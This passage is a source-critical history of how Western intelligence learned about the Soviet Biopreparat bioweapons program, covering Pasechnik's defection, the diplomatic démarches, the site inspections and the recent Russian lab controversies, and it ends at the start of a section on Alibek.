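Sverdlovsk drew attention to a military laboratory but revealed nothing about Biopreparat. By late 1985, however, American analysts had a good outline of how the civilian half of the program worked. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), an interagency memorandum, reported that over the past decade the Soviet Union had begun using genetic engineering to develop new biological and chemical agents. Secret research institutes across the country did the work and kept small quantities of the resulting organisms. When ordered, they would send these to selected plants of the civilian microbiological industry, which could switch to weapons production within days or weeks, so the Soviets did not need large, long-term stockpiles.

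This is close to what insiders later said about the institutes and the mobilization plants. It even places the plants in the right industry, since Biopreparat formally belonged to the agency that ran that industry. But the memorandum says only that the institutes "reportedly" worked this way. It says the Soviets might have tested prototypes from 1981 onward, but analysts could not firmly connect any known test with the new program. The CIA's released text, which has many passages blacked out, does not name Biopreparat. An annex describes Ovchinnikov as the head of a council coordinating civilian biotechnology at more than 200 institutions but does not mention his part in the weapons program.

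The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 booklet was more assertive, stating that the Soviet Union was developing and producing biological agents and had not reduced its offensive work since the Convention took effect. But its section on organization covered only the Chemical Troops, a force of about 45,000 that handled decontamination and, according to the booklet, also oversaw weapons development. It did not mention Biopreparat or the Fifteenth Directorate. The agency may have left out secret information, so the omission does not prove that it was unaware of either body. Outside scientists, however, could read only the booklet, with its exaggerated account of Sverdlovsk, while the more accurate description of the civilian institutes stayed secret.

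### American scientists in Moscow and Leningrad, October 1989

The academy member who accepted the meat story in 1986 had also recommended scientific exchanges as the best way for each country to understand the other's work accurately. An American delegation led by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg took part in such an exchange on 6 and 7 October 1989, about three weeks before Pasechnik defected. The National Academy of Sciences (1989) recorded the discussions in a confidential report.

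The Soviet hosts in Moscow were well prepared and seemed eager to cooperate. They proposed that each country set up a parliamentary committee that could inspect the other's territory. A Soviet colonel, K. Rayevskiy, objected that an American plan to limit research quantities was too lax, because he calculated that it would allow 500 tons of anthrax. He also presented a list of activities that the Convention should permit, which included studying the structure and possible effects of biological weapons. His list would still have allowed countries to make such weapons, up to the amounts needed for defensive research.

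The next day the delegation became the first foreigners to visit the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad. The chief of the General Staff had approved the visit at the last minute. The director said the institute did no secret work and manufactured nothing, and the visitors saw a cell-culture system of only 1.5 liters. When they asked about research on defense against biological attack, he replied that his staff studied natural diseases but their methods would also work against weapons. The Americans could question technical claims, such as the institute's disputed discovery of Rift Valley fever in Afghanistan, but could not check whether the institute was typical of Soviet military biology.

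The visitors' itinerary did not include Pasechnik's institute, although it was in the same city. They noticed that the civilian institute in Moscow where they met had laboratories with world-class equipment, mostly from the West, while the laboratories at the military institute were comparatively primitive. In hindsight this fits a program that had placed its advanced research in civilian institutes, but at the time the visitors could just as naturally have concluded that Soviet military biology was backward.

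### Why the evidence stayed weak

Biological weapons work is hard to detect from outside. Nuclear and chemical programs had left visible signs after the war, but even good photographs of Vozrozhdeniye, a real test site, left analysts undecided. The trucks and roadblocks at Sverdlovsk were visible only because there had been an accident. Getting inside a building was of limited help, because the same research could serve peaceful or military purposes. The Defense Intelligence Agency conceded in a booklet that peaceful and military disease research were "virtually indistinguishable".

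Spies or defectors could have explained the purpose of the work, but the agencies had few. The informants on Sverdlovsk included several local residents and two dentists who had heard about the deaths from doctors they knew. Some reported a gas explosion or an accident at a chemical factory. Wampler and Blanton's summaries do not identify any of them as a weapons scientist. Because of the cover stories and clearances inside the program, even an employee might not have known its purpose.

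Assumptions about what the Soviets would want made weak evidence easier to dismiss. Christopher Davis, who worked on the British Defence Intelligence Staff from 1987 to 1996, says in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that many people believed the United States had abandoned biological weapons because they did not work. They concluded that the Russians would not bother to develop them. Davis says the American program had in fact been highly successful. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads might also seem to have little use for biological weapons, and Soviet generals had apparently thought much the same before 1971.

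The agencies also damaged their own credibility. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and cited this charge together with Sverdlovsk as evidence that Moscow was violating the Convention. A special intelligence estimate endorsed the yellow rain charge in 1982, and the 1985 memorandum treated it as proven. Later investigations, some of them involving Meselson, found it unsubstantiated. Scientists who knew how weak the yellow rain case was had good reason to distrust the agencies' claims about anthrax, even though those claims were correct.

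### Whether the West missed the program

The Carnegie Endowment (2010) says the CIA "missed" the Soviet program, and compares this with its failures to detect biological weapons work in South Africa in the 1980s and in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. Davis disagrees, saying that by the mid-to-late 1980s British intelligence firmly believed there was a substantial secret offensive program. He told Frontline that "we knew quite a lot of the bones", but not the detail needed to establish what the weapons were.

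The 1985 memorandum supports Davis. It described secret institutes and convertible civilian plants, so the agencies can hardly have missed the program altogether. The Carnegie view is more convincing for the 1970s. Biopreparat was six years old when the first reports from Sverdlovsk arrived, and the CIA still considered a biological warfare accident only one possibility. The agencies also underestimated the program's size and ambition, even while publicly accusing Moscow.

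"Knew" may also be too strong for the later years. American analysts were about as confident of yellow rain as they were of the Soviet weapons program, and outsiders could not tell from their evidence which charge was true and which was false. Still, it would be unfair to expect the analysts to have known everything. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, an assessment of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, points out that the book could describe only two of the program's weapons, even after numerous interviews with former participants. Davis set a lower standard, requiring only evidence strong enough to justify accusing another government openly. He says that British intelligence could not meet this standard until Pasechnik arrived.

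## Pasechnik's defection and what he told the British

### The director and his institute

Pasechnik was born in Stalingrad in 1937, trained as a physicist at the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute, and then researched biological uses of polymers. According to Saxon (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*, he wanted to develop new antibiotics. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* reports that in 1974 the Ministry of Defense offered him his own laboratory in Leningrad, with an unlimited equipment budget and a staff of 400. But in his first interview, Pasechnik told Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, that he had to fight for staff, equipment and buildings, and that the institute's work began in earnest only in 1980.

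The institute's official purpose was to develop vaccines and new ways to protect crops. Pasechnik said that nobody ever told him directly why it existed and that he learned the program's aims from top secret documents sent to him. The Times' obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) says he first grew suspicious when military biological warfare officers joined the staff.

Biopreparat used the institute mainly to develop equipment and methods for its other sites. Because the laboratories stood in the middle of a city, where Alibek and Handelman say highly dangerous agents were forbidden, the staff worked with harmless vaccine strains. An institute at Obolensk, outside Moscow, handled the dangerous bacteria, and Vector handled viruses. The institute worked on tularemia, a bacterial disease, from 1983 to 1985. In 1984 Biopreparat's council ordered intensive work on plague to begin the following year.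 The institute also studied how to adapt cruise missiles to carry biological weapons.

### What he could and could not know

Pasechnik knew about more than his own institute because he sat on Biopreparat's Scientific and Technical Committee, which consisted of the institute heads. Newsweek's *Planning a Plague* says this showed him how the rest of the organization applied his work. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) lists his institute among Biopreparat's four major research institutes. Later accounts sometimes inflate his rank. The narrator of Mangold and Gilmore's television documentary *Plague War* (1998) calls him "the top official of Biopreparat", but he was one director among many and ranked below Alibek.

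Pasechnik had little access to the military half of the program because it was compartmented. He could report what the military ordered from his institute, but he could not list its stockpiles or describe its war plans. He told Urban that many high-ranking officials must have known Biopreparat's real purpose. He inferred this from how the Soviet system usually worked and had not seen evidence of what particular leaders knew.

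Pasechnik also said he learned only after defecting that the work broke a treaty. The claim is plausible, since other Biopreparat scientists say the same, but it made his fifteen years as a director look better.

### His reasons for leaving

Pasechnik told Urban that he left out of "disgust" and a desire to "help stop the programme". According to The Times, he had at first accepted that the Soviet Union needed to keep pace with the United States. When he stopped believing this, he tried to move his institute into medical research. The authorities refused to let him test a compound developed as a cancer drug and used it in the plague work instead.

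Alibek remembers Pasechnik being unhappy for more personal reasons. At their last meeting in Leningrad, Pasechnik told him that he was 51, did not know whether he had accomplished what he wanted, and would soon have to retire (the weapons programs retired people at 55). He may also have had the motives he gave in Britain, since he could hardly have confessed his disgust to Alibek, who was first deputy head of Biopreparat.

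### Paris, October 1989

Saxon, drawing on a 1994 book by the journalist James Adams, says that Pasechnik began planning his defection in 1988 but had never been allowed to travel abroad. In the summer of 1989 he volunteered to complete a purchase from a French maker of laboratory equipment. Alibek, who approved the trip, recalls that Pasechnik mentioned an invitation from a French manufacturer about six months before he left, and that Pasechnik telephoned a few months later to make sure he could still go.

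The fullest account of Pasechnik's last days in France comes from his deputy, Nikolai Frolov, who told it to Alibek by telephone. Alibek and Handelman published it ten years later. Pasechnik flew to France with a colleague from the institute, and the two were due home on a Saturday in late October. Frolov then called to tell Pasechnik about a meeting of Biopreparat's managers near Moscow. Pasechnik said he needed time to prepare, asked his colleague to book him a Friday flight, and suggested that the colleague stay the extra day.

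On Friday morning the colleague found Pasechnik lying on his bed fully dressed, with cigarette butts all over the floor, although Pasechnik did not smoke. Pasechnik hugged him and said goodbye with a Russian word that implies a long parting. When the colleague landed in Moscow the next day, Pasechnik's wife was at the airport, still waiting for her husband. He was not on Sunday's flight either, and on Monday Frolov called Alibek. Judging by the days of the week, Pasechnik disappeared on 20 or 27 October.

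Pasechnik had asked the British embassy in Paris for asylum. Saxon says he telephoned the embassy, while Zilinskas says he turned up there unexpectedly. The Times adds that he first slipped away from his KGB minder. Alibek mentions a colleague but no minder, though the colleague may also have been acting as one. British intelligence checked Pasechnik's identity within a few hours, flew him to England and put him in a safe house. His wife and children eventually joined him.

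Urban wrote that Pasechnik defected on a business trip to Britain, and Newsweek reported that he was attending a scientific conference in London when he defected. The Paris version is much better supported, because Alibek's account of the French trip comes from the Soviet side and fits what British and American writers later reported.

### The debriefing

Christopher Davis of the Defence Intelligence Staff helped question Pasechnik. Shortly after Pasechnik arrived, Davis and his superior received a first message about what he had said. Davis told Frontline that his heart sank when he read it, because it described a program that was at least partly "strategic". Over the following months, Davis and colleagues from other departments went through the details with Pasechnik. They wrote papers that reached the top of the British government and brought in the Americans very early.

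Accounts of how long Pasechnik's debriefing took range from months to several years. Both may be right, since by the spring of 1990 the British had learned enough to protest to Moscow but could still go back to him with new questions.

Later accounts often name David Kelly, a microbiologist at the Ministry of Defence, as another of the debriefers, but his part is harder to document. In Mangold and Gilmore's film, Davis confirms that he debriefed Pasechnik, while Kelly speaks only about inspecting the Soviet sites in 1991. Kelly may well have been one of the unnamed colleagues Davis mentions.

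### What was new

The CIA's 1985 memorandum had already outlined a system of secret institutes and civilian plants that could be converted to weapons production. Pasechnik identified the institutes as parts of one organization, Biopreparat, and explained how they divided the work. Davis described it to Frontline as a huge, expensive and highly secret network that had operated continuously since the early 1970s.

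Press reports from 1993 indicate the scale he described. Urban wrote that Biopreparat had 25,000 employees and cost 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s. Newsweek gave the same number of employees and reported at least 18 research facilities, six idle production plants and a storage complex in Siberia. Smithson later put Biopreparat's weapons staff at about 30,000, so if the press figure came from Pasechnik, his estimate was slightly low. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimated that Biopreparat had cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years. That also averages 100 million a year, but Pasechnik may have been the source of both figures.

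The word "strategic" alarmed Davis because it settled a long argument among analysts about what a Soviet program would be for. Tactical weapons are used on the battlefield, while strategic weapons can change the outcome of a whole war, usually by striking the enemy's homeland. Pasechnik doubted that biological shells would be much use in battle, since the fighting could be over before anyone fell ill. He told Urban that plague used against a city of 100,000 people would kill about half of them and cause panic across the country. He also said that Biopreparat's council had discussed using disease for sabotage, because a government could deny having caused an outbreak.

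Pasechnik's evidence on plague was strong because his own institute had worked on it. It is less clear what he said about smallpox. Davis names plague and smallpox as the two main strategic agents, but he was speaking in 1998, after visiting Vector and after Alibek's defection. Urban's article, based on an interview with Pasechnik, mentions other viruses at Vector but not smallpox. According to the Independent's review of Richard Preston's *The Demon in the Freezer*, Preston claims that Pasechnik told his debriefers about orders to make smallpox deadlier by genetic engineering. He may have, but Vector did that work, so his knowledge was probably secondhand.

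The suspicion of genetic engineering also predated Pasechnik's defection, since the 1985 memorandum had reported it. He added that a program to create antibiotic-resistant plague had begun in 1984 and had become a top priority of Biopreparat's plan for the second half of the decade. He also told Urban that the work had not succeeded by the time he left. Later writers have often omitted this qualification. CounterVortex, for instance, reports that research under Pasechnik's direction led to a resistant variety.

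### The claim that the program was ten times larger

Many accounts say Pasechnik revealed a program ten times larger than the West had suspected. CounterVortex says he made this comparison himself to British intelligence, but he is unlikely to have known what the West suspected unless his debriefers told him.

The people who worked on the problem do not give this figure in their published interviews, and it does not appear in the articles published when Pasechnik first spoke in public. Davis does not compare the program's size with earlier estimates. Gary Crocker, who followed the subject at the State Department's intelligence bureau, told Mangold and Gilmore that there were "a lot more facilities than we knew" and that the Americans had underestimated the program, but he did not say by how much. Those who repeat the figure do not supply the baseline it needs, such as an earlier Western count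 of staff or sites. The figure may come from a classified comparison, but without a primary source the evidence supports at most Crocker's statement that the program was much larger than the Americans had thought.

### How far the British could check him

British officials had good reason to be careful with Pasechnik's information. The Irish Times reports that they treated it with caution at first because the West knew little about him. The Independent's reviewer suggests that Pasechnik and Alibek may have embellished what they knew to please their new hosts. Pasechnik also wanted foreign governments to stop the program, which gave him a motive to make it sound as alarming as possible.

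The debriefing reports remain secret, so the checks on Pasechnik's account are known only in outline. Analysts could compare it with the fragments they already had. For instance, it explained the institutes and convertible plants in the CIA's memorandum, and he described Vozrozhdeniye Island as a place where scientists tested weapons on tethered animals. But this comparison was weaker evidence than it looks, because Davis and his colleagues already believed in the program, and a similar but false story would also have matched their expectations.

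Months of questioning by specialists were a harder test, because an impostor might have memorized an organization chart but would have struggled to answer detailed questions about laboratory work he had never supervised. What Pasechnik claimed to know also suited his rank, with the most detail about his own institute and the work it did for others. In his public interview he admitted that the resistant plague was unfinished and that he doubted the value of biological shells. Someone trying to frighten his listeners would probably have left out both points.

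None of this could show what was happening inside the buildings. Until someone visited the sites, the British could not check whether Pasechnik's institute had the test chambers he described, what Vector was doing with viruses, or how far the plague work had progressed. His figures for staff and spending were equally hard to check.

In 1992 the Russian government partly confirmed Pasechnik's account when it declared to the United Nations that offensive research had taken place at Leningrad, Obolensk and Vector, three of the places he had described. That December Urban visited the Leningrad institute and met Pasechnik's successor, Yevgeny Sventitsky, who said the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. According to Pasechnik, Sventitsky had once run its explosive test chamber. Another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe the new director.

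### When the public learned his name

Urban's article in The Spectator, a British weekly, named Pasechnik on 23 January 1993. It said that the British press had never named him before, and announced an interview with him on the BBC program Newsnight. Newsweek's article, dated 1 February, also named him and quoted from the broadcast. Zilinskas is therefore mistaken in writing that Pasechnik was not publicly identified until 1994, in a British newspaper.

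The journalist William Kucewicz wrote to Matthew Meselson about the Sverdlovsk investigation on 15 March 1993, and his letter confirms the dates of both articles, which it cites by title (Kucewicz 1993). Saxon likewise says that the British government allowed Pasechnik to speak in early 1993. Zilinskas cites a 1994 publication by Adams, and probably mistook Adams's book of that year, which told the story at greater length, for the first account. Urban claimed only to be the first in the British press to name Pasechnik, so a foreign publication may have named him earlier.

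## What Britain and the United States did with the testimony

Britain shared Pasechnik's account with the United States almost at once, but the two governments waited more than six months before confronting Moscow. When President Bush met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989, he did not mention biological weapons. Soviet officials, who could guess what Pasechnik was telling the British, spent the winter arguing about how much to admit.

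The papers that Vitaly Katayev kept at the Central Committee record part of this argument. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) summarizes eight of them. In a draft memorandum of 19 December 1989, an official noted a high-level decision to go on blaming the Sverdlovsk outbreak on natural causes, but hinted that the military compound might have been involved. On 5 January the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a proposal for slightly more openness. The ministry wanted to tell the West that the Soviet Union was investigating the outbreak and to exchange some information with the Americans.

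The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected five days later. He insisted that there had been no accident at the compound and said an exchange would contradict earlier Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, backed down the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, still complained that Karpov had no right to disclose anything about the subject. The Foreign Ministry had abandoned a very modest proposal within a day of Yazov's objection, so Western diplomats could expect little help from it.

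### The démarche of 14 May 1990

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered their joint démarche. Alexander Bessmertnykh, first deputy to Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, was one of the officials who received it. According to Bessmertnykh's notes, the ambassadors said they had information that the Soviet Union was running a large, secret biological weapons program.

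Western accounts give earlier dates. Leitenberg puts the démarche in mid-March, and Davis told Frontline that it came in April. The Soviet documents are better evidence because officials wrote them at the time, and the Kremlin began reacting the day after the ambassadors' visit. Leitenberg's own count of later Western approaches also begins in May. Davis may have been remembering when Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, authorized the démarche.

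Gorbachev asked for a memorandum on the program, and on 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent him one. Hoffman considers it very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners. He finds Gorbachev's earlier role unclear but thinks the memorandum proves that Gorbachev knew some details from that day on. That knowledge made Gorbachev's later denials to Western leaders dishonest, but he may not have known the program's full extent, since the people informing him had reasons to hide it.

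Two days after the memorandum, Shevardnadze took the American secretary of state, James Baker, sightseeing in Zagorsk, a monastery town northeast of Moscow that also housed the military's virology institute. In the car, with only two interpreters present, Baker handed him a short paper on what the United States knew. Baker recalled Shevardnadze saying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". Bush raised the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper in July.

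Officials met twice in Zaikov's office at the end of that month to draft a reply. On 1 August, at Lake Baikal, Shevardnadze used their talking points, which included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs, he alluded to an unpleasant story that might have made Baker doubt his honesty, and added that "lying is always unproductive".

The denials passed through several people who knew they were false. Alibek recalls in his memoir that he took one draft reply to Karpov, who said he knew it was untrue. Both men still helped send it on. By Leitenberg's count, British and American leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised the program with Gorbachev or Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times from May 1990 to July 1991, but did not get it closed.

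### Why the protest stayed private

The Soviet government already knew that Pasechnik had defected, so secrecy did little to protect him as a source. The main reasons for secrecy were political. Gorbachev was facing German reunification, the end of the Warsaw Pact, food shortages and independence movements in the Baltic republics and Georgia. Western governments had a lot to lose if he fell, and a public accusation might have strengthened his opponents. Davis told Frontline that the policy came from the very top in both countries. The two governments offered Moscow a way to end the program without public humiliation.

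The two governments also had reason to worry that people would not believe them, because many scientists would have wanted more than one defector's word after the disputes over yellow rain and Sverdlovsk. Neither government used the Convention's complaints procedure, which a Soviet veto could have blocked.

Because Britain and the United States kept the dispute private, Soviet leaders could repeat their denials without defending them in public. But a public quarrel might have ended the negotiations that got Western experts into Biopreparat's institutes.

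### Four institutes in January 1991

A small British and American team arrived in January 1991 and spent two weeks visiting four officially civilian institutes: Pasechnik's in Leningrad, two south of Moscow, and Vector in Siberia. Unlike the American scientists who had visited Leningrad in October 1989, the new team knew which institutes to ask for and what kind of equipment to look for. Davis, a member of the team, says the hosts were well aware of this.

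Soviet officials had also prepared. They had expected for years that the Convention might acquire inspectors, and they had cover stories ready. They filled the schedule with long speeches, banned video and took any photographs themselves. The laboratories were "clean and sparkling". When the staff could not pass something off as pharmaceutical or biotechnological work, they said it was for defense, as the closed legend required. Some of the staff may never have heard of the Convention before the visit, and Davis thinks they were afraid of being held personally responsible under international law.

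At an immunology institute, the visitors noticed weapons on the wall of a guardroom by the entrance, although everyone there wore civilian clothes. The team spent about two days at Obolensk, where Biopreparat worked on dangerous bacteria. In one large room they found a six-sided steel chamber that was dark inside. The hosts said the bulb or the switch was broken. When a colleague passed Davis a small flashlight, one of the Russians grabbed it and would not let go for several minutes, apparently because he thought it was a secret device for taking samples.

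Inside, Davis saw heavy dents in the inner steel of the chamber's double door. He thought tests with explosives had caused them, but the hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it did not fit. Davis did not believe this, and such a poor excuse suggests that the hosts had something to hide. But the dents cannot show what the chamber's users were trying to learn. A defensive program might also release organisms by explosion to test detectors or masks, and General Yevstigneyev later gave a similar reason for the trials in the Aral Sea.

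At Vector, Davis's group entered two buildings, 6 and 6A, that he believes no other outsiders have ever seen. The scientists there mentioned they were cloning the DNA of a form of smallpox. The visitors asked whether Vector had any smallpox virus, and the scientists said no. The tour then stopped for an hour or more while the staff phoned around the site, presumably to ask what to say. At other times, according to Davis, Russian scientists justified their interest in smallpox by citing the danger from old corpses in the permafrost.

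These answers were suspicious, but the first two could both have been true, because researchers can clone pieces of a virus's DNA without keeping the live virus. Keeping live virus at Vector would have broken the World Health Organization (WHO) rule that kept the Soviet collection in Moscow, but would not by itself have proved that the virus was meant for weapons.

Davis was certain that the smallpox work was for weapons. When Frontline asked what had convinced him, he named the test chambers, which were of the kind needed for offensive work. He conceded that a scientist can always claim to be studying a virus out of curiosity, but said the context mattered because the team was following up firm indications that a weapons program existed. Much of that context came from Pasechnik. The visits therefore confirmed that Biopreparat had the equipment for the work Pasechnik described, but they were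 only partly an independent test of his account of its purpose. Without that account, an inspector could have concluded only that the institutes were well funded and their staff nervous and evasive.

### The American sites and Yeltsin's admission

A Soviet delegation made a return visit to the United States in late 1991. It included people from Biopreparat and the Ministry of Defense, and Davis presumes that the KGB sent someone too. At Pine Bluff, the arsenal in Arkansas where the Army had destroyed its weapons, they saw old equipment rusting and buildings converted to other uses. The Americans described their former program in more detail than many American and British officials had ever heard, hoping that the Soviets would be equally open, even if only in private.

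Davis thinks the tour convinced some of the delegation, while others told the new Russian leadership that the United States could restart its program within months, a claim he calls nonsense. But like Petrovsky's tour in 1972, the visit could not rule out a program somewhere else.

Boris Yeltsin took over from Gorbachev at the end of December 1991. During a stop in Britain early in 1992, he told officials that the weapons program was continuing and that he felt Gorbachev's government had deceived him. He said he wanted to dismiss the program's chiefs, close the institutes and move the scientists to useful work. Leitenberg writes that the United States then forced him to admit publicly that the program existed and had continued until March 1992. This was stronger confirmation than anything the inspectors had found, because the head of state was now contradicting his predecessor's denials.

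Davis also remembers Yeltsin saying that the program had studied the influence of various substances on human genes. Davis feared that this meant weapons that could act on a person's genes. A Russian general later called the remark a mix-up. Davis is sure of the words but accepts that what Yeltsin meant is open to doubt, so the remark does not establish that such a project existed.

Western suspicion continued after Yeltsin's decree of April 1992. According to Leitenberg, Yeltsin kept the officials he had promised to dismiss, who had advised him in January to continue the program. More insiders then left Russia, and one of them, a scientist from Pasechnik's old institute, said that offensive work was still going on. After these defections, Britain and the United States told Russia that the program continued and pressed it into signing a joint statement in Moscow in September 1992.

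### The Trilateral process

Under the September statement, British and American experts could visit any nonmilitary biological site in Russia to settle doubts about it, with the right to take samples and interview staff. These terms were much better than those of January 1991. Russian experts would then make comparable visits to Britain and the United States. The three governments also agreed in principle to visits to military sites, but they left the rules to a working group.

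Western teams visited former weapons plants and institutes in Russia in October 1993 and January 1994, and Russian teams toured American and British sites in return. Among the sites the Russians chose was a factory in Indiana owned by the drug company Pfizer. The US Army had built it during the Second World War to make biological weapons, so the Russians could say they were asking the same questions about America's past that the Americans were asking about Russia's. Reciprocity required Western governments to open private companies and their commercial secrets to foreign experts. Davis says Biopreparat's managers had already used commercial secrecy against Western visitors by declaring work commercially secret.

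The process broke down over military laboratories. Russia wanted equal access to American and British military sites, and the negotiators never agreed on the rules. Leitenberg blames the Russian delegations, which he says "ran these negotiations into the ground" between 1993 and 1996. President Clinton and his officials appealed repeatedly to Yeltsin, but he had lost interest. Russia's demand for reciprocity was reasonable in itself, but it also gave the Russian military a convenient way to avoid unwanted visits.

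Insiders had been much more useful in getting foreigners into the civilian institutes. Pasechnik could name the sites and suggest what to ask there, and after further defections the Western governments could reject the claim that the program was over. But this information gave them no power over the Ministry of Defense, and even with a complete map of its laboratories they could not have entered without Russian consent.

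The civilian half shrank, but mainly for other reasons. Davis says money was already short before Pasechnik left, and Biopreparat had finished enough of its research that it could leave some of the work to plants that would sit idle until a war. By 1998 some employees had gone six months without pay. General Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's head, still held much the same job, and the British team never managed to meet him in several years of exchanges. Leitenberg is satisfied that the sites in the later Western conversion programs went on to do legitimate work.

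### The Russian sites in 2026

No comparable evidence exists for the Ministry of Defense's three main biological laboratories, which include the Sverdlovsk compound and the virology institute at Zagorsk. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that there was "no way of knowing" whether they still had an offensive program. He was also troubled by a February 2012 article in which Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those based on "new physical principles" that Russia should develop. The Convention would forbid a genetic weapon that used biological agents. But Putin listed genetic weapons alongside "wave" and "psychophysical" weapons without explaining any of them, so the list is poor evidence of a particular project.

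The American government has gone further than Leitenberg. The State Department charged in a report, quoted in Arms Control Today (2005), that Russia "continues to maintain an offensive [biological weapons] program". The accusation still stood in October 2026, when Euronews' *Death in Russian lab raises questions over plague pathogen bioweapon research* (2026) reported that the United States accused Russia and other states of developing banned biological weapons. A government's formal judgment deserves more weight than a rumor, but outsiders cannot examine the secret intelligence behind this one.

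Russia has become less open about its armed forces in general. The State Department (2025) noted in its April report on arms control compliance that Russia had last supplied its annual military data in December 2021. The Vienna Document, a military transparency agreement, requires Russia to share this data with other European states and the United States. Russia said it was responding to countries that had stopped applying the agreement to it after the invasion of Ukraine.

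A 28-year-old technician at the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Institute in Siberia entered hospital with severe pneumonia on 29 September 2026 and died a few days later. Her death raised suspicions of a laboratory accident. Meduza's *Hospitals in Irkutsk impose quarantines after an employee at an anti-plague institute* (2026) relates two accounts from the Russian press, one that she had caught plague before returning from Thailand and another that she had broken a test tube containing plague bacteria.

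The Russian public health agency denied that there had been an accident and said doctors had found no trace in her body of the microorganisms she worked with. But the head of the neighboring region of Buryatia wrote that the woman had died of plague, then changed this to "may have died". Several hospitals imposed quarantines, and the authorities isolated 197 people, none of whom showed signs of illness.

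Foreign governments and WHO had to ask Moscow for the facts. The United States made a formal request, according to Knox's *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026). WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026) says that the agency learned of the death from the media, and that Russia then reported negative tests for dangerous pathogens in the patient and her contacts. WHO found no evidence that an infection was spreading, but the patient still had no confirmed diagnosis. On 10 October, Russia was reporting more than 5,500 tests and WHO was still asking for more information, according to ABC News' *Mystery surrounds young worker's death at Russia lab studying severe diseases* (2026).

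Plague therefore remains a suspicion. Even a confirmed case would point at most to an accident, because the institute studies plague and may lawfully keep the bacteria. In *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026), a biodefense expert says that Russia's anti-plague institutes have been important in preventing outbreaks but also have a history of supporting the Soviet weapons program. That history is a reason to ask questions about Irkutsk, but it isn't evidence of weapons work there now. News of the case got out within days, whereas the first reports from Sverdlovsk took about six months to reach the West.

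Journalists have also begun doing some of the work once left to intelligence agencies. In September 2026, *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets*, an investigation by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, linked a scientific center on a closed island to an institute accused of developing biological weapons for the Russian military. Bordovskyi's (2026) Ukrainian summary of the investigation says that Russia built the center between 2021 and 2025 on Lisy Island in the Tver region. Its director, Vladimir Maksimov, used to head a military virology center and came from the Ministry of Defense's 48th Central Research Institute.

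These details support a connection with military biology but do not establish what the center's scientists are working on. According to NV's *HUR*, a report on a Ukrainian news site, a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence said only that the laboratory "may" be doing research related to biological weapons. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in the accusation. The published evidence resembles what American analysts had on Vozrozhdeniye in the 1950s: a closed island with new buildings and a military connection. Such evidence would also fit a defensive laboratory.

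## Alibek's account and which parts have held up

Ken Alibek reached the United States in October 1992, a month after Russia signed the joint statement in Moscow. He had run a weapons plant and then helped run all of Biopreparat, so he could describe much that Pasechnik had never seen. He became the program's best-known witness. Other evidence supports some of his public claims much better than others.

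### From army doctor to headquarters

Alibek was born in Kazakhstan in 1950 and trained as a military doctor. He joined Biopreparat in 1975 and worked at two of its standby plants before taking over a third, Stepnogorsk, in 1983, aged 32. In NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors*, a joint interview with the American weapons veteran William Patrick, he says his task there was to develop a new anthrax weapon. Officially he was deputy director of Progress, the commercial plant next door. His secret title was "war commander", and he was to switch the plant to weapons production if Moscow sent a coded message. He moved to Biopreparat's headquarters in 1987 and became first deputy head in spring 1988.

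In Moscow, Alibek had meetings every week at army headquarters, the Kremlin or the Central Committee, but compartmentation still limited what he learned. Alibek and Handelman write that a KGB officer once stood behind Alibek while he read Brezhnev's secret order for Stepnogorsk, and let him see only the sections about his own duties. Years later, he asked General Vladimir Lebedinsky, who commanded the Fifteenth Directorate, what had really caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Lebedinsky replied that the answer would be contaminated meat however often Alibek asked.

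### The American sites, December 1991

Alibek joined the Soviet delegation to the United States believing that the Americans also had a weapons program and had hidden it better. Military intelligence had briefed the group with surveillance photographs and identified one building at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research base in Maryland, as a test chamber. The visitors insisted on seeing it and found a pile of road salt, which a colonel tasted to make sure.

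Some buildings at Dugway, a proving ground in Utah, alarmed Alibek because they looked so much like parts of Stepnogorsk. But the doors were rusty, the paint was flaking, and there were no animals or cages. At Pine Bluff he picked up a dusty notebook with entries from 1973, and in a building where workers had once filled small bombs he met biologists doing research useful for organ transplants. When one of the Soviet officers stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to inspect it, Alibek decided the search was absurd. He told Frontline that he also knew Soviet intelligence had no information about any other American sites. He accepted that secret work might exist elsewhere, so his conclusion rested partly on trust in Soviet intelligence.

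The delegation's ten-page report went to the Kremlin with a summary stating that the visit had proved that an American weapons program existed. General Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, wrote part of the summary. Alibek told Frontline that General Yevstigneyev had threatened to fire subordinates who found no evidence of such a program. Alibek left the army on 13 January 1992 and Biopreparat soon afterwards. The American visit was probably not his only reason, because Kalinin had been holding Alibek's letter of resignation from the army since the failed coup of August 1991. Alibek was also a Kazakh and no longer felt that Russia was his country.

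### Leaving Russia

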